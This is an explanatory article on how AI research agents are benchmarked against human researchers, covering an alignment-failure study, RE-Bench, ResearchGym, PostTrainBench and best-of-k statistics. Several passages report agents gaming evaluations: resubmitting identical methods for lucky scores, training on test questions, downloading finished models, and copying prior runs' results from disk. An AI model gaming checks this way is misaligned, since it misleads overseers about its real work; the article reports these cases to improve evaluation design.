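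The recruitment was careful. The participants had relevant publications, received decent pay, and chose their own topics, and the review should have removed plainly unsound proposals. However, the participants only proposed methods and could not run them.

One published proposal, on deception, shows what the recruited researchers had to leave open. Its author planned to find facts that the target model reliably knows, pressure the model to deny them, and keep the prompts that worked. The model would then be trained on its own answers to the same questions without the pressure. The proposal gives a learning rate and other settings as "starting values to tune", and describes what to do if the training is too weak or damages the model's other abilities. These precautions are sensible because a first version rarely works and the author would not be there to fix it.

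### How the study scored a method

For each benchmark b, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (1 − baseline_b)

where baseline_b is the target model's score before training. They call the remaining gap the headroom. If a model starts at 0.60 and training takes it to 0.80, the method has closed half the headroom. The formula has the same form as the "performance gap recovered" of the weak-to-strong study, with a perfect score in place of a stronger model.

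The overall score is the geometric mean of the closed fractions, which for k benchmarks is the k-th root of their product. If any benchmark fails to improve, the whole score is zero. Take three benchmarks on which a method closes 80%, 70% and 0% of the headroom. The ordinary average is 50%, but the geometric mean is

(0.80 × 0.70 × 0)^(1/3) = 0

If the method closed just 10% on the third benchmark, the geometric mean would jump to 38%.

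Chen and colleagues chose this rule so that a method would have to improve results on every benchmark. This is sensible, because a method that works on two tests of deception but fails on a third may only have taught the model to recognise a style of question. When they had agents optimise for a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise.

However, the rule makes feedback very valuable. After every trial, the agents saw how much of the headroom they had closed on each benchmark. An agent that scored 80%, 70% and 0% would know which benchmark to work on next, and a small repair there would raise its overall score by 38 points. A researcher whose idea had the same results received a zero, rather than the 50% an ordinary average would have given, and never found out why. Some of the human zeros may therefore belong to methods that needed only one repair to get a respectable score.

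A method also had to pass a capability check, because training can make a model harmless by making it useless. The evaluator tested each trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. It disqualified the method if, on any of these tests, the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. For example, if the original model scores 60%, with an interval from 57% to 63%, a trained model with an interval from 49% to 55% fails. One with an interval from 53% to 59% passes, even though it has probably lost a little ability. Here too the agents learned the result and could try a gentler version, while the human participants had to guess how much training they could apply without failing the check.

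### Results on the seven shared failures

The agents' improvements look real, regardless of how one interprets the comparison with people. Their best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the headroom. For every failure, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. In simulated conversations with Petri, an open-source tool that tests for misbehaviour over several turns, the agents' methods did better than the untrained model on almost every failure. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 trials, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance, but none of these attempts became a reported result.

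On each of the seven failures that people proposed ideas for, the agents' best method closed more headroom than the best human idea. The human scores below do not account for the capability check.

| Failure | Human ideas | Best human idea | Agents' winning method | Hours until agents led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 67% | 14.5 |
| Deception | 6 | 68% | 82% | 9.7 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 26% | 7.4 |
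| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 60% | 6.7 |
| Power seeking | 1 | 23% | 41% | 3.5 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 15% | 79% | 2.8 |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0% | 96% | 0.0 |

The agents' lead ranges from 14 points, on both deception and sycophancy, to 96 points on reward hacking. Recruitment and the scoring rule were the same for every problem, so even within one study the measured advantage depends heavily on the problem.

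All nine human ideas for social bias and reward hacking scored zero. The only human idea for power seeking closed 23% of the headroom but failed the capability check. So for these three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the check scored above zero, and the agents' lead is weak evidence of how agents compare with a working human method.

On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 10.9 hours. On the four failures where people had a working method, it took 8.6 hours. These times start at the agents' first proposal, so they exclude the literature survey. Because the agents worked in a team of five, 8.6 hours can represent up to 43 hours of agent work, compared with at most eight hours of one person's work for each human idea.

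Most of the agents' lead probably comes from being able to test and revise, not from having better initial ideas. They led from the first proposal only on reward hacking. For the other six failures, a team needed between 2.8 and 14.5 hours of trial and revision to pass the best human idea. The test is imperfect because for most failures the agents had to beat the best of several human ideas. But power seeking had only one human idea, and the agents still needed 3.5 hours to pass it when only safety scores are compared.

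Chen and colleagues accept much of this. They write that because the researchers could not iterate, "we do not treat this as a direct comparison". They add that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. They think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find. Their abstract makes a stronger claim, that the human methods "underperform the best AAR methods", where AAR stands for automated alignment researcher.

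The agents' lead on deception also depends heavily on whether people are represented by their average or their best. The agents' 82% is 14 points above the highest-scoring human idea, or about 20% better in relative terms, which is the figure Anthropic gives in a summary for general readers. A chart on the same page instead compares the agents' average over several runs, 85%, with the average of the six human ideas, 20%, a lead of 65 points. Both comparisons are accurate, but only the first shows whether any of the recruited researchers had an idea as good as the agents' best.

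An evaluator could even out the conditions by giving people the same graphics processor, the same scores after each trial and two days to work, or by having the agents submit untested proposals. The study did neither. It did include agent runs that started from the human ideas, and these did no better than runs without them, but they do not show what the researchers would have done with the feedback.

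### Whether the recruits were strong enough

Chen and colleagues also doubt that their participants represent the strongest alignment researchers. People at frontier laboratories may have greater incentives, more resources and more time to develop an idea. The participants averaged 2.5 years in the field, which is enough to become competent, but few people do their best work by then. We can't infer from the study how much a stronger sample would have scored. Even excellent researchers could not have finished far ahead of the agents on reward hacking, where the agents closed 96% of the headroom, but they could have on sycophancy, where the agents closed 26%.

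Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to a comparison with frontier-lab staff. Chen and colleagues asked agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had received some training relevant to alignment, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The agents tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on Petri. The released Claude Opus 4.8, which had gone through the full process, closed 72%.

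The human work, which was done by a frontier laboratory rather than 28 individuals using a web form, came out seven points ahead of the agents'. But the agents were optimising for the Petri score, while Anthropic's process had to produce a model fit for release in every respect. The agents' solution needed only about 2,400 training examples. Chen and colleagues warn that it addresses ten measured failures and does not amount to overall alignment. I would not be surprised if a team at Anthropic that spent 60 hours on only this score did better than 72%, but nobody has reported trying.

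### Whether people should have AI tools

Chen and colleagues let participants use AI assistants to search for papers and write up a proposal, but the idea had to be the participant's own. Otherwise, a participant could submit an idea from Claude Opus 4.8, and the study would compare the model with itself. The rule is hard to enforce because an originality check can detect copied text more easily than a borrowed idea.

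*AppSci-Bench*, by contrast, let its participants use Claude Code running the model under test. Its seven tasks imitate the work of an applied scientist who builds AI agents for businesses, such as an agent that checks supplier invoices against contracts. Another language model plays the client, describing the job in broad terms and giving details only when asked. Each participant's agent and each AI-built agent then went through the same tests.

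Averaging the published scores over the seven tasks gives three values for the measured advantage, depending on which of the two human attempts counts.

| Human score on each task | Humans | Agent | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger attempt | 0.66 | 0.54 | −0.12 |
| Mean of both attempts | 0.58 | 0.54 | −0.04 |
| Weaker attempt | 0.49 | 0.54 | +0.04 |

Two people given the same task and assistant differed by 17 points on average, much more than the 4-point gap between the mean human and the agent. With only two people per task, different participants could easily have reversed the result.

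Even with access to the model, the people worked differently from it. They drew out 83% of the client's requirements, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 4.8 working alone. They typically went back to the client with questions more than 20 times, whereas the agent tended to ask its questions first and then build. Drawing out more requirements did not always lead to a higher score. On a task about making slides, both people drew out 88% of the requirements and still scored below the agent's average.

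The recruited researchers used Claude Code, while the agent in the baseline ran in the benchmark's own software. Models generally scored higher in their developer's software, so some of the apparent human contribution may come from a better tool.

Whether recruited researchers should be allowed to use AI depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An employer deciding whether to let an agent work alone should compare it with employees as they now work, and most of them have an AI assistant. Testing whether a model has reached expert level requires a baseline of people working without AI. An assisted baseline rises with every new model, so a lead over it in 2026 would mean something very different from a lead in 2024. If the budget allows, the evaluator can recruit both groups and also learn how much the assistant helps.

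### Reporting standards for human baselines

Evaluators will keep making different choices about human baselines, so readers need to know what those choices were. For language benchmarks, Declerck and colleagues recommended training participants properly and paying them enough to care about the result, much as developers put effort into improving a model. They wanted evaluators to report how many people they hired and how, what they paid per hour, and what background the participants had. They also asked for each person's answers, so that readers could calculate the average, best and pooled scores themselves instead of relying on the one the evaluator chose.

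Model developers often report less than this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites K. Wei and colleagues (2025) on developers who claim that a model scores "above human average" without making clear how expert those humans were. On a virology test, the average member of the public sets a very different baseline from the average virologist.

Under the standard, developers should describe the human participants, report statistics on their performance, and explain how they elicited it. The last requirement mirrors one for models. Developers try different prompts and tools to get a model's best performance in a dangerous-capability test, and readers should be able to see whether anyone made a similar effort for the people. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one was unsuitable or impractical and offer another point of comparison. The standard covers chemical and biological benchmarks, but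 its authors expect that extending it to tests of AI self-improvement would be fairly simple.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but often inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of the reports.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* grades how an evaluation is reported, not how it is designed, so a comparison can comply fully and still be unfair. Chen and colleagues disclose their participants' experience, pay, time limit and recruitment, and state that people could not revise their ideas. Readers can see from this why the agents had the advantage, but cannot tell what the participants would have scored with two days and a graphics processor.

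## Competition entries and published results as the human baseline

Many evaluators avoid the cost of recruiting researchers by using existing human results, such as entries in data-science competitions, published benchmark scores, and human-written software that an agent can try to improve. They can give an agent the same problem and compare its score with the human one.

Those people were working for their own purposes, though, and the evaluator did not choose their goals or budgets.

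| Human reference | What the people were trying to do | How long they had | What an agent may know of their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition leaderboard | Raise one score, for a prize or a rank | Days to months | The winning solutions, if entrants published them |
| Published method | Improve on earlier methods by enough to publish | Usually unrecorded | The paper and its code, unless the evaluator hides them |
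| Tool or model that people built | Make something useful for many purposes | Often years | The tool itself, if the agent can download it |

When an agent outscores a competition entry or published result, developers often say that it beat the state of the art. The win is good evidence of research ability only if the human result was the best available, the people who produced it were trying for the same score, and the agent did not have their solution. The agent should also be able to win again on another run.

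### Competition leaderboards

The leaderboard method comes from MLE-bench (Chan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 75 past Kaggle competitions. Kaggle is a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. According to Kirgis and colleagues, a program scores the agent with each competition's own metric and compares the result with the human leaderboard.

Competition leaderboards are useful as a human baseline mainly because people and agents pursue the same score. But some teams work for months while others upload one quick attempt, so an agent that finishes ahead of 70% of them may not have beaten many serious competitors.

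In October 2025, Luo, Du and colleagues ran a ten-day competition, described in *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026), with 17 challenges from six industries, such as predicting insurance fraud or the shelf life of food. The 29 teams, with 80 members in total, could use any AI tools they liked. After the competition, the researchers ran AI systems on the same challenges without human help and worked out where each would have ranked.

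In each challenge, a team's score depends on its rank r among the n teams that submitted something:

q = (n + 1 − r) / n

The best team gets 1, the last gets 1/n, and a team that did not submit gets 0. The overall score averages the challenges within each industry, then averages those results across the six industries.

The best AI system was MorphMind, a data-analysis agent running on Claude Opus 4.7. It scored 0.510, which would have placed it 9th of 29. On average, it finished around the middle of the teams that submitted to a challenge. Its overall rank would have been higher than that because many teams skipped challenges. The median team scored 0.156, about what a team would get by finishing in the middle in five challenges and skipping the other twelve. Even GPT-4o, a much older model that wrote one script per challenge, beat the median team with a score of 0.183.

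The best human team scored 0.860, far ahead of every AI system. This gap is also hard to interpret, because the agents had ten minutes per challenge, or less than three hours for all 17, while the teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions per challenge, each of which returned a score. Nobody has reported how the agents would have done with the same time and feedback.

Luo and colleagues also designed the challenges so that standard methods would do badly. They used images or documents to hide information that affected the answer, and checked that a standard method using only the main data table fell short. The agents mostly relied on standard methods and made poor use of the images. The challenges fairly test whether an agent can apply industry knowledge, but they don't show how agents compare with people on typical data-science work, where a standard method may be good enough.

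The report concludes that people working with AI do better than either alone. The competition had no group of people working without AI, so it cannot show that the combination does better than people alone. The teams' accounts do suggest what people contributed. Several teams tried autonomous agents and then switched to directing an AI assistant themselves. Some chose a model with a slightly lower validation score because they suspected that the higher-scoring one had overfitted. In *Evaluating large language models in biomedical data science challenges* (2025), Ma and Ji report that graduate students who used language models on biomedical Kaggle challenges often came close to the top human entries, with little programming of their own.

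### Three months of competition and one prompt

*Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research* (Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues, *Cell Reports Medicine*, 2026) compared language models with past entrants to the DREAM Challenges, competitions in which research teams make predictions from shared biomedical data. Sarwal and colleagues gave eight models one prompt per task, asking for code in R or Python, and then ran the code. The models could not revise their code after seeing the results, so they were not agents in the sense used here. Four of the eight produced no working code for any task.

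| Task | Measure | Best code from a model | Median team | Top team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of pregnancy, from gene activity in blood | Error in weeks (lower is better) | 5.42 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Age of the placenta, from chemical marks on DNA | Error in weeks (lower is better) | 1.12 | 2.5 | 1.24 |
| Preterm birth, from vaginal bacteria | AUROC (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Early preterm birth, from vaginal bacteria | AUROC (higher is better) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

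AUROC measures how well a method separates two groups, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The models were about level with the median team on three tasks and beat the winning team on the placenta task.

The human teams had advantages on the three tasks where the models did no better than the median. They had three months, could usually submit three to five times and keep the best result, and had feedback from the test data. On the two preterm-birth tasks, they also had more data about each patient. Conditions were closer on the placenta task because neither side had feedback from the test data.

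The placenta result is therefore the best candidate for a real win over the top of a leaderboard. The difference has a p-value of 0.02, which is above the 0.0125 threshold that a standard correction for testing four tasks would set. The winning code used ridge regression, a standard statistical method, on the DNA data alone. The best team had combined several stages of a more complicated method and added clinical information. If the result holds up, it shows that competitors missed a simple and better solution during the three-month competition. The top score was the best that anyone had submitted, which is a weaker standard than the best a good statistician could have achieved.

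### The withheld method of a published paper

A published paper gives the evaluator a method that experts developed and other experts reviewed. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) is a benchmark built from five papers that won distinctions at machine-learning conferences in 2025. It keeps each paper's data, scoring code and comparison methods but removes the paper's new method, so the agent has to invent its own. The agent can run experiments, search the literature and score its work at any time.

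Garikaparthi and colleagues call each paper's published result a soft upper bound, because an agent can in principle exceed it. They divide the agent's score by the published score, so 1 means that the agent did as well as the paper. Their main agent ran on GPT-5 and made three runs on each paper, with $10 for model calls and 12 hours per run. Its mean score was 0.39, or 0.76 when counting only the best of the three runs for each paper. Some low scores came from runs that never produced a valid result on the main task.

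The agent's score of 0.76 overstates its progress towards the state of the art, because it began with methods that were already close to it. Dividing the scores of the strongest supplied methods by the authors' scores gives an average of 0.95, so an agent that only reran those methods would have easily beaten 0.76.

One of the five problems was to train a model on new tasks without making it forget old ones. The agent's best accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 86.8% for the supplied method and 88.0% for the authors' method. The agent therefore reached 0.91 of the authors' accuracy. But on a scale where the supplied method scores 0 and the authors' method scores 1, which is how the weak-to-strong study measured the gap recovered, the agent scores about −5. The second figure is more useful here because the question is whether the agent improved on the supplied method.

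The agent did so in one run out of 15, which also counts as the benchmark's only win over a paper's authors. The problem was to explain which parts of a time series had led a model to its prediction, and the paper used two versions of its main metric. On the first, the agent scored 0.589 against the authors' 0.463, which is 27% higher. On the second, it scored 0.525 against 0.602, which is 13% lower and also below the supplied method's 0.573. The claim that the agent beat the state of the art depends on averaging the ratios of its scores to the authors', which gives 1.07.

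The agent's method was at least new, and it differed from the withheld one. In most other runs, agents settled on one idea early and tried small variations of it. More than 20 runs on the forgetting problem all used the same basic approach. On a problem about processing materials science text, the authors had built a new dataset from thousands of documents, while the agents wrote pattern-matching rules.

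The human results in this comparison are heavily selected. Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 distinguished papers, which conferences had selected from many more submissions. Researchers whose ideas failed mostly did not publish, so their failures don't lower the human score, whereas all of the agent's failures count towards its mean of 0.39. An average researcher given the same starter files and 12 hours would probably also fall short of the published results, but the study didn't test this.

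The results also come from older, weaker models. Garikaparthi and colleagues found the same unreliability when they tried Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex with twice the budget, but developers have since released much stronger models.

### Models and agents that people built

People's finished products can also serve as the baseline. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on post-training, the stage of development that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent received a small raw model, one benchmark to improve on, internet access and ten hours on one graphics processor. The human baseline was the developer's official assistant version of the same model. The full test paired four models with seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations.

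The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official versions. The raw models scored 7.5%, or 18.1% with a few worked examples in the prompt. Adding those examples, without any training, was therefore enough to get about two-thirds of the agent's improvement.

Agents did beat the official versions on some combinations of model and task. Function calling requires a model to turn a request into a correctly written command for another program. An agent running on GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought one of Google's small models to 89% on this task, while Google's own version scored 67%. But the same agent averaged 31% on function calling across the four models, compared with 85% for the official versions.

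The agent's win over Google's model is weak evidence that it is better at post-training than Google's engineers, because Google was trying to make a model that was good at many things, while the agent was optimizing for a single benchmark. Its win over Hugging Face's SmolLM3, by 91% to 84%, is somewhat better evidence, because Hugging Face had trained that model specifically to use tools. The agent's overall deficit of 28 points is just as hard to interpret, because official post-training uses thousands of GPU hours. A direct comparison would give engineers the same conditions as the agent, with one benchmark and ten hours.

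Agents can also draw on human expertise. *AutoTrainess* (2026) describes an interface that gives agents reusable instructions, based on human experience, for planning, data preparation, training and evaluation. On the same benchmark, agents with this interface consistently beat agents with only a command line.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible, has a clearer human reference because people and agents have the same goal. Kirgis and colleagues list a 2026 report from the company Prime Intellect that agents exceeded the human baseline there by searching many training configurations. A new record does beat the state of the art, but contestants publish their code and build on one another's records, so an agent that starts from the latest one only has to improve on it a little and does not have to rediscover the earlier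 advances.

### An agent built by people and an agent that rewrote itself

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI used a human-built agent as the baseline in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (September 2026). The company had spent two years developing this agent, which improves code against a metric. The experiment started with a different agent, a pared-down version of an earlier one called AIDE. A program repeatedly rewrote that agent's code for eight days without changing the underlying language model. The program kept a rewrite only if it raised the agent's score on hidden test data, which happened seven times in 99 attempts.

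They then compared the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used to choose the rewrites. The ranges are one standard error, and higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Self-improved agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: programming contests | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-bench: 22 of the 75 competitions | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
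| FML-Bench: machine-learning research code | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2: one forecasting task | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Srikanth and colleagues say that the self-improved agent "matches or exceeds" the human-built one on all four evaluations. It is clearly ahead only on the programming contests. On MLE-bench and FML-Bench, the differences are about the size of the measurement error or smaller. The weather gain is large, but it comes from a single task with three runs per agent.

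The starting agent's scores show how strong the human baseline was on each benchmark. On the programming contests, the human-built agent did no better than the starting agent, so two years of development had apparently given it no edge over a pared-down agent on such problems. The self-improved agent's biggest clear win was therefore over a weak baseline. On FML-Bench, the human-built agent had a real lead over the starting agent, and the self-improved agent only matched the human-built one. Srikanth and colleagues also base their case for a strong baseline on FML-Bench. Their human-built agent scores higher there than six others, but by small margins, and they left out the agent that the benchmark's creators designed.

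Catching up in eight days is still impressive, but the human-built agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, also proposed the rewrites. The comparison is therefore between a human-built tool and what that tool produced in eight days of searching. A company can use it to judge whether such a search is worth paying for, but it is weaker evidence about whether agents could have designed a good research agent without people's earlier work.

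Besides good benchmark scores, Weco's engineers needed code that they could maintain and that worked with the rest of their product. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that the self-improved agents are complex and hard to interpret, which could make them harder to deploy.

### Contamination

If people have already solved a problem, an agent may be able to find their solution. This contamination, like reward hacking, inflates agents' measured advantage over humans because it raises only the agents' score.

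A model may have learned the solution in training, since winners of Kaggle competitions often publish explanations and code. Garikaparthi and colleagues list MLE-bench among the benchmarks with this risk. An agent with web access can also look for the solution during the test. In the post-training benchmark, some agents trained their models on the test questions, and others downloaded an existing assistant model instead of training their own. Rank and colleagues used a language model to detect such cases and assigned the raw model's score to those runs.

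Agents can also find answers in files on the computer. During early tests by Garikaparthi and colleagues, an agent that could not generate some required data searched the disk, found the folders of previous runs and copied the results. The researchers isolated the runs from one another before collecting their final results.

A model can't have memorised a paper that appeared after its training data ended, so Garikaparthi and colleagues chose papers from 2025. They also limited web search to material from before October 2024 and blocked 160 addresses where copies of the papers or code might be found.

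These precautions have limits. Researchers often circulate a paper months before a conference publishes it, so a 2025 paper may have been online in 2024. A list of blocked addresses covers only the copies the evaluators know about. The protection also expires, because a model trained in 2026 may have all five papers in its training data. That data may also include the records of earlier agents' attempts, which Garikaparthi and colleagues released with the benchmark.

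They also tested how much a leaked idea might help by describing the core idea of the withheld method to the agent, without giving it any code. On the materials-science problem, this raised the score from 0.49, the best of three ordinary runs, to 0.83, which was still below the supplied method. On the forgetting problem, it made almost no difference. On a third problem, the agent understood the idea but could not make it work, and scored 2% of the authors' result. For this agent, turning an idea into working code was the harder part. A more capable agent could probably make better use of the same hint, so contamination is likely to matter more as agents improve.

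Using new data gives stronger protection against models having seen solutions in training. Luo and colleagues generated the datasets for their competition, so no solutions existed when it began. They have since published the data and examples of strong entries, which later models may learn from.

Sarwal and colleagues did not test whether their models had seen the published DREAM solutions. Prior exposure probably doesn't explain the win on the placenta task, because the model's method was quite different from the winning team's. On the blood task, the models only matched the median team, even though the winning methods had been in print since 2021.

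Even an agent that has never seen the solution may have an unfair advantage over people who competed years ago, because it can use methods that researchers have invented since. Using these methods is not cheating, and an employer would want the agent to use them. But part of the measured advantage then comes from progress in the field, which would also help people who entered the same competition today.

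An evaluator can avoid published solutions by using questions from unpublished papers, as Kirgis and colleagues did. With published problems, an evaluator can compare an agent's results on problems from before and after its training data ended. If the agent does much better on the older problems, and they are no easier, it has probably seen some of the answers.

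## Equal time, equal money or equal attempts

Evaluators can't control how much time went into a competition entry or published method that they reuse. If they run both the human and AI sides themselves, they can set the budgets, but no design makes hours, money and attempts all equal.

Write k for the number of attempts a side makes, τ for the hours each attempt takes and c for the cost of an hour. Then

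hours T = kτ and money M = cT

People and agents can't spend both equal time and equal money on a task, because they cost different amounts per hour. In the August 2026 study of alignment failures, Chen and colleagues paid researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model-call fees. Attempts also differ in length. A researcher could spend eight hours on an idea, whereas five agents working for 48 hours tested about 150 methods, or about one per 1.6 agent-hours.

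Suppose four researchers each spend the full eight hours on one idea, for a total of 32 hours and $4,800. The agents' matching budget depends on what the evaluator holds equal:

| Held equal | Agent hours | Agent cost | Agent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 6.4 | $26 | 4 |
| Hours of labour | 32 | $128 | 20 |
| Money | 1,200 | $4,800 | 750 |

An evaluator could accurately describe any of these rows as an equal budget, but the agents get four attempts in the first row and 750 in the last. The $4 per agent-hour excludes the cost of the graphics processors that train the models. The weak-to-strong runs cost $22 per agent-hour with computing included, and at that price the agents in the last row would get only 218 hours and about 136 attempts.

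### RE-Bench at two, eight and 32 hours

RE-Bench, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues published in 2024, is the best-known comparison at several budgets. It consists of seven machine-learning research engineering problems, called environments, and a program scores every solution. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The designers wanted problems on which most experts could "make progress" in eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

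The environments measure different things, so the designers put all results on one scale:

normalised score = (result − starting solution) / (reference solution − starting solution)

Participants who don't improve on the solution they were given score 0, and those who match the designers' reference solution score 1.

With a total of two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, even though the problems, people, models and scoring were the same. At 32 hours their lead was clearer.

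These results depend partly on how each side's hours were divided into attempts. All the human attempts lasted eight hours, so the two-hour human score records people's progress a quarter of the way through. Someone with six hours left may well spend the first two reading code and preparing a slower but better approach, so people told to finish in two hours would probably have scored higher. The 32-hour human score is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, whereas an agent can fit 64 attempts into 32 hours if each run lasts half an hour. The 32-hour comparison therefore tests how much each side gains from starting again, since neither had 32 hours to work on one solution.

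The factor of four may overstate the agents' lead, because zero on the scale means no improvement. If the experts averaged 0.1 after two hours (an invented figure), the agents would have averaged 0.4, less than halfway to the reference solution.

These results are for models from late 2024, and the human lead at eight hours has very probably gone. METR later reused the seven environments in a larger set of tasks, in which an agent passes if it reaches the average score of human runs lasting seven to nine hours. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that, by early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 had an even chance of completing a task that takes a person 12 hours. A model at that level should pass eight-hour tasks more often than not. However, the estimate pools many kinds of task, so it is not a RE-Bench score, and it does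 not show how agents compare with humans at 32 hours.

### The best of k attempts

RE-Bench gives each side credit for its best attempt, a rule known as best-of-k. How much that rule is worth depends on k and on how widely the attempts vary. If a side's attempts are independent and each has probability F(x) of scoring at most x, then

P(best of k ≤ x) = F(x)^k

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best is

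E[best of k] = μ + e_k σ

where e_k depends only on the number of attempts.

| Attempts k | e_k |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 150 | 2.65 |
| 750 | 3.15 |

The first few extra attempts help most. Going from one attempt to four raises the expected best score by about one standard deviation, and going from four to 150 raises it by another 1.6. If a side's attempts all score about the same, even many extra attempts will barely raise its best score.

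The discussion so far assumes that the score measures quality exactly. Real scores also depend on the choice of test questions and on chance in training, so part of a winner's score is due to luck, as in the weak-to-strong study.

Suppose that the true quality of methods varies with a standard deviation σ_q of 8 points and that measurement adds independent noise with a standard deviation σ_ε of 6. Scores then have a standard deviation of √(8² + 6²) = 10 points. The winner's expected score is μ + 10e_k, but its expected true quality is only

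μ + e_k σ_q² / √(σ_q² + σ_ε²) = μ + 6.4e_k

| Points above the average method | Best of 4 | Best of 150 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's score on the test that chose it | 10.3 | 26.5 | 16.2 |
| Winner's expected score on a fresh test | 6.6 | 17.0 | 10.4 |

In the first row, evaluators choose the best attempt by its test score and report that same score. In the second row, they choose it on a validation set and report its score on separate test data. In this example, choosing on the test adds almost six points to the lead of the side with 150 attempts.

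A separate test doesn't remove the remaining 10.4 points, because the best of 150 methods is better than the best of four and will stay better on new data. But in this example both sides draw their methods from the same distribution, so the gap reflects how many methods each side tried rather than how good it is at thinking of them.

### Four human ideas and 150 agent methods

The August 2026 study compared about four human ideas with roughly 150 agent methods on each of seven alignment failures. If all the scores came independently from the same normal distribution, the best agent method would score about 1.6 standard deviations higher, on average, than the best human idea, simply because there were more agent methods. This expected gap ranges from 1.3 standard deviations for jailbreaks, which had seven human ideas, to 2.65 for power seeking, which had one.

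A simpler calculation doesn't assume a normal distribution. If all 154 methods for a failure were equally likely to be the best, an agent's method would win with probability 150/154, or 97%. Given the actual number of human ideas for each failure, the agents would win on all seven about 82% of the time. So the agents' seven wins are almost no evidence that their ideas were better. The size of their leads is more informative, but judging it requires knowing roughly how the scores were distributed.

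The scores were certainly not normally distributed. On deception, the six human ideas averaged 20% of the headroom and the best reached 68%. A normal distribution with that average would need a standard deviation of about 38 points to typically produce a best of 68% in six attempts. Its expected best of 150 attempts would be around 120%, which is impossible because scores cannot exceed 100%. This ceiling limits what extra attempts can add, so the normal model overstates their benefit when the best methods are already near 100%. A method also scored zero if it failed to improve any one benchmark. If 70% of ideas scored zero, there would be a 24% chance that all four human ideas did, and practically no chance that all 150 agent methods did. In this case, extra attempts help more than the normal model predicts.

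The agents' methods were not independent either. They shared results and code, and tended to settle on one approach. For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues found that 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Attempts that resemble one another contain fewer real chances to find something better. If every pair of attempts has correlation ρ, the expected best becomes

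μ + √(1 − ρ) e_k σ

If the agent's 150 attempts have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.75, the best one is expected to score 1.32 standard deviations above the mean, instead of 2.65 if they were independent. The agent's advantage over four independent human ideas, due only to making more attempts, then falls from 1.6 standard deviations to 0.3.

But the agents also learned from their results and built later methods on what had worked. This violates independence in the other direction, because a search with feedback can do far better than 150 attempts made without it.

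The human count is probably too low as well. Experienced researchers who submit one idea have usually thought of several and discarded the weaker ones. Agents also ranked a few candidates before each proposal, but nobody counted the discarded ideas on either side. If people discarded more, their four submissions should count as more than four random draws.

These effects don't cancel exactly, so 1.6 standard deviations could overstate or understate what the difference in the number of attempts contributed. It is still large enough that the comparison needed some adjustment for that difference. One option would be to repeatedly draw four agent methods at random and take the best each time, as in the eight-attempt example at the start. Drawing from the whole run would still give the agents credit for feedback, so drawing from the first proposals of many separate runs would come closer to the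 conditions the humans worked under.

#### Choosing on the benchmark and on separate data

Chen and colleagues handled noise more carefully in other parts of the study. For their later tests, they chose the leading method that scored best on a benchmark the agents had never seen, treating that benchmark as a validation set. The final test was Petri, the tool that simulates conversations. They did not use its scores to select anything, so the gains on Petri are evidence of real improvement.

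The comparison with people, however, used the same scores that the agents had been trying to improve. The agents' best entry was selected by its score and then compared with people on that same score, as in the first row of the earlier table. The benchmarks averaged about 200 test examples each, though some may have had as few as 25. For a model that gets half the answers right, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points with 200 examples and 10 with 25. As a share of the remaining headroom, the standard error would be twice as large.

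The agents that resubmitted the same model were trying to exploit this noise, which one of them called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One lucky re-run reached the top three on its leaderboard. The monitor caught these cases because the agents repeated a method outright. An agent that submits 20 slightly different versions of a method gains from the same luck without breaking any rule.

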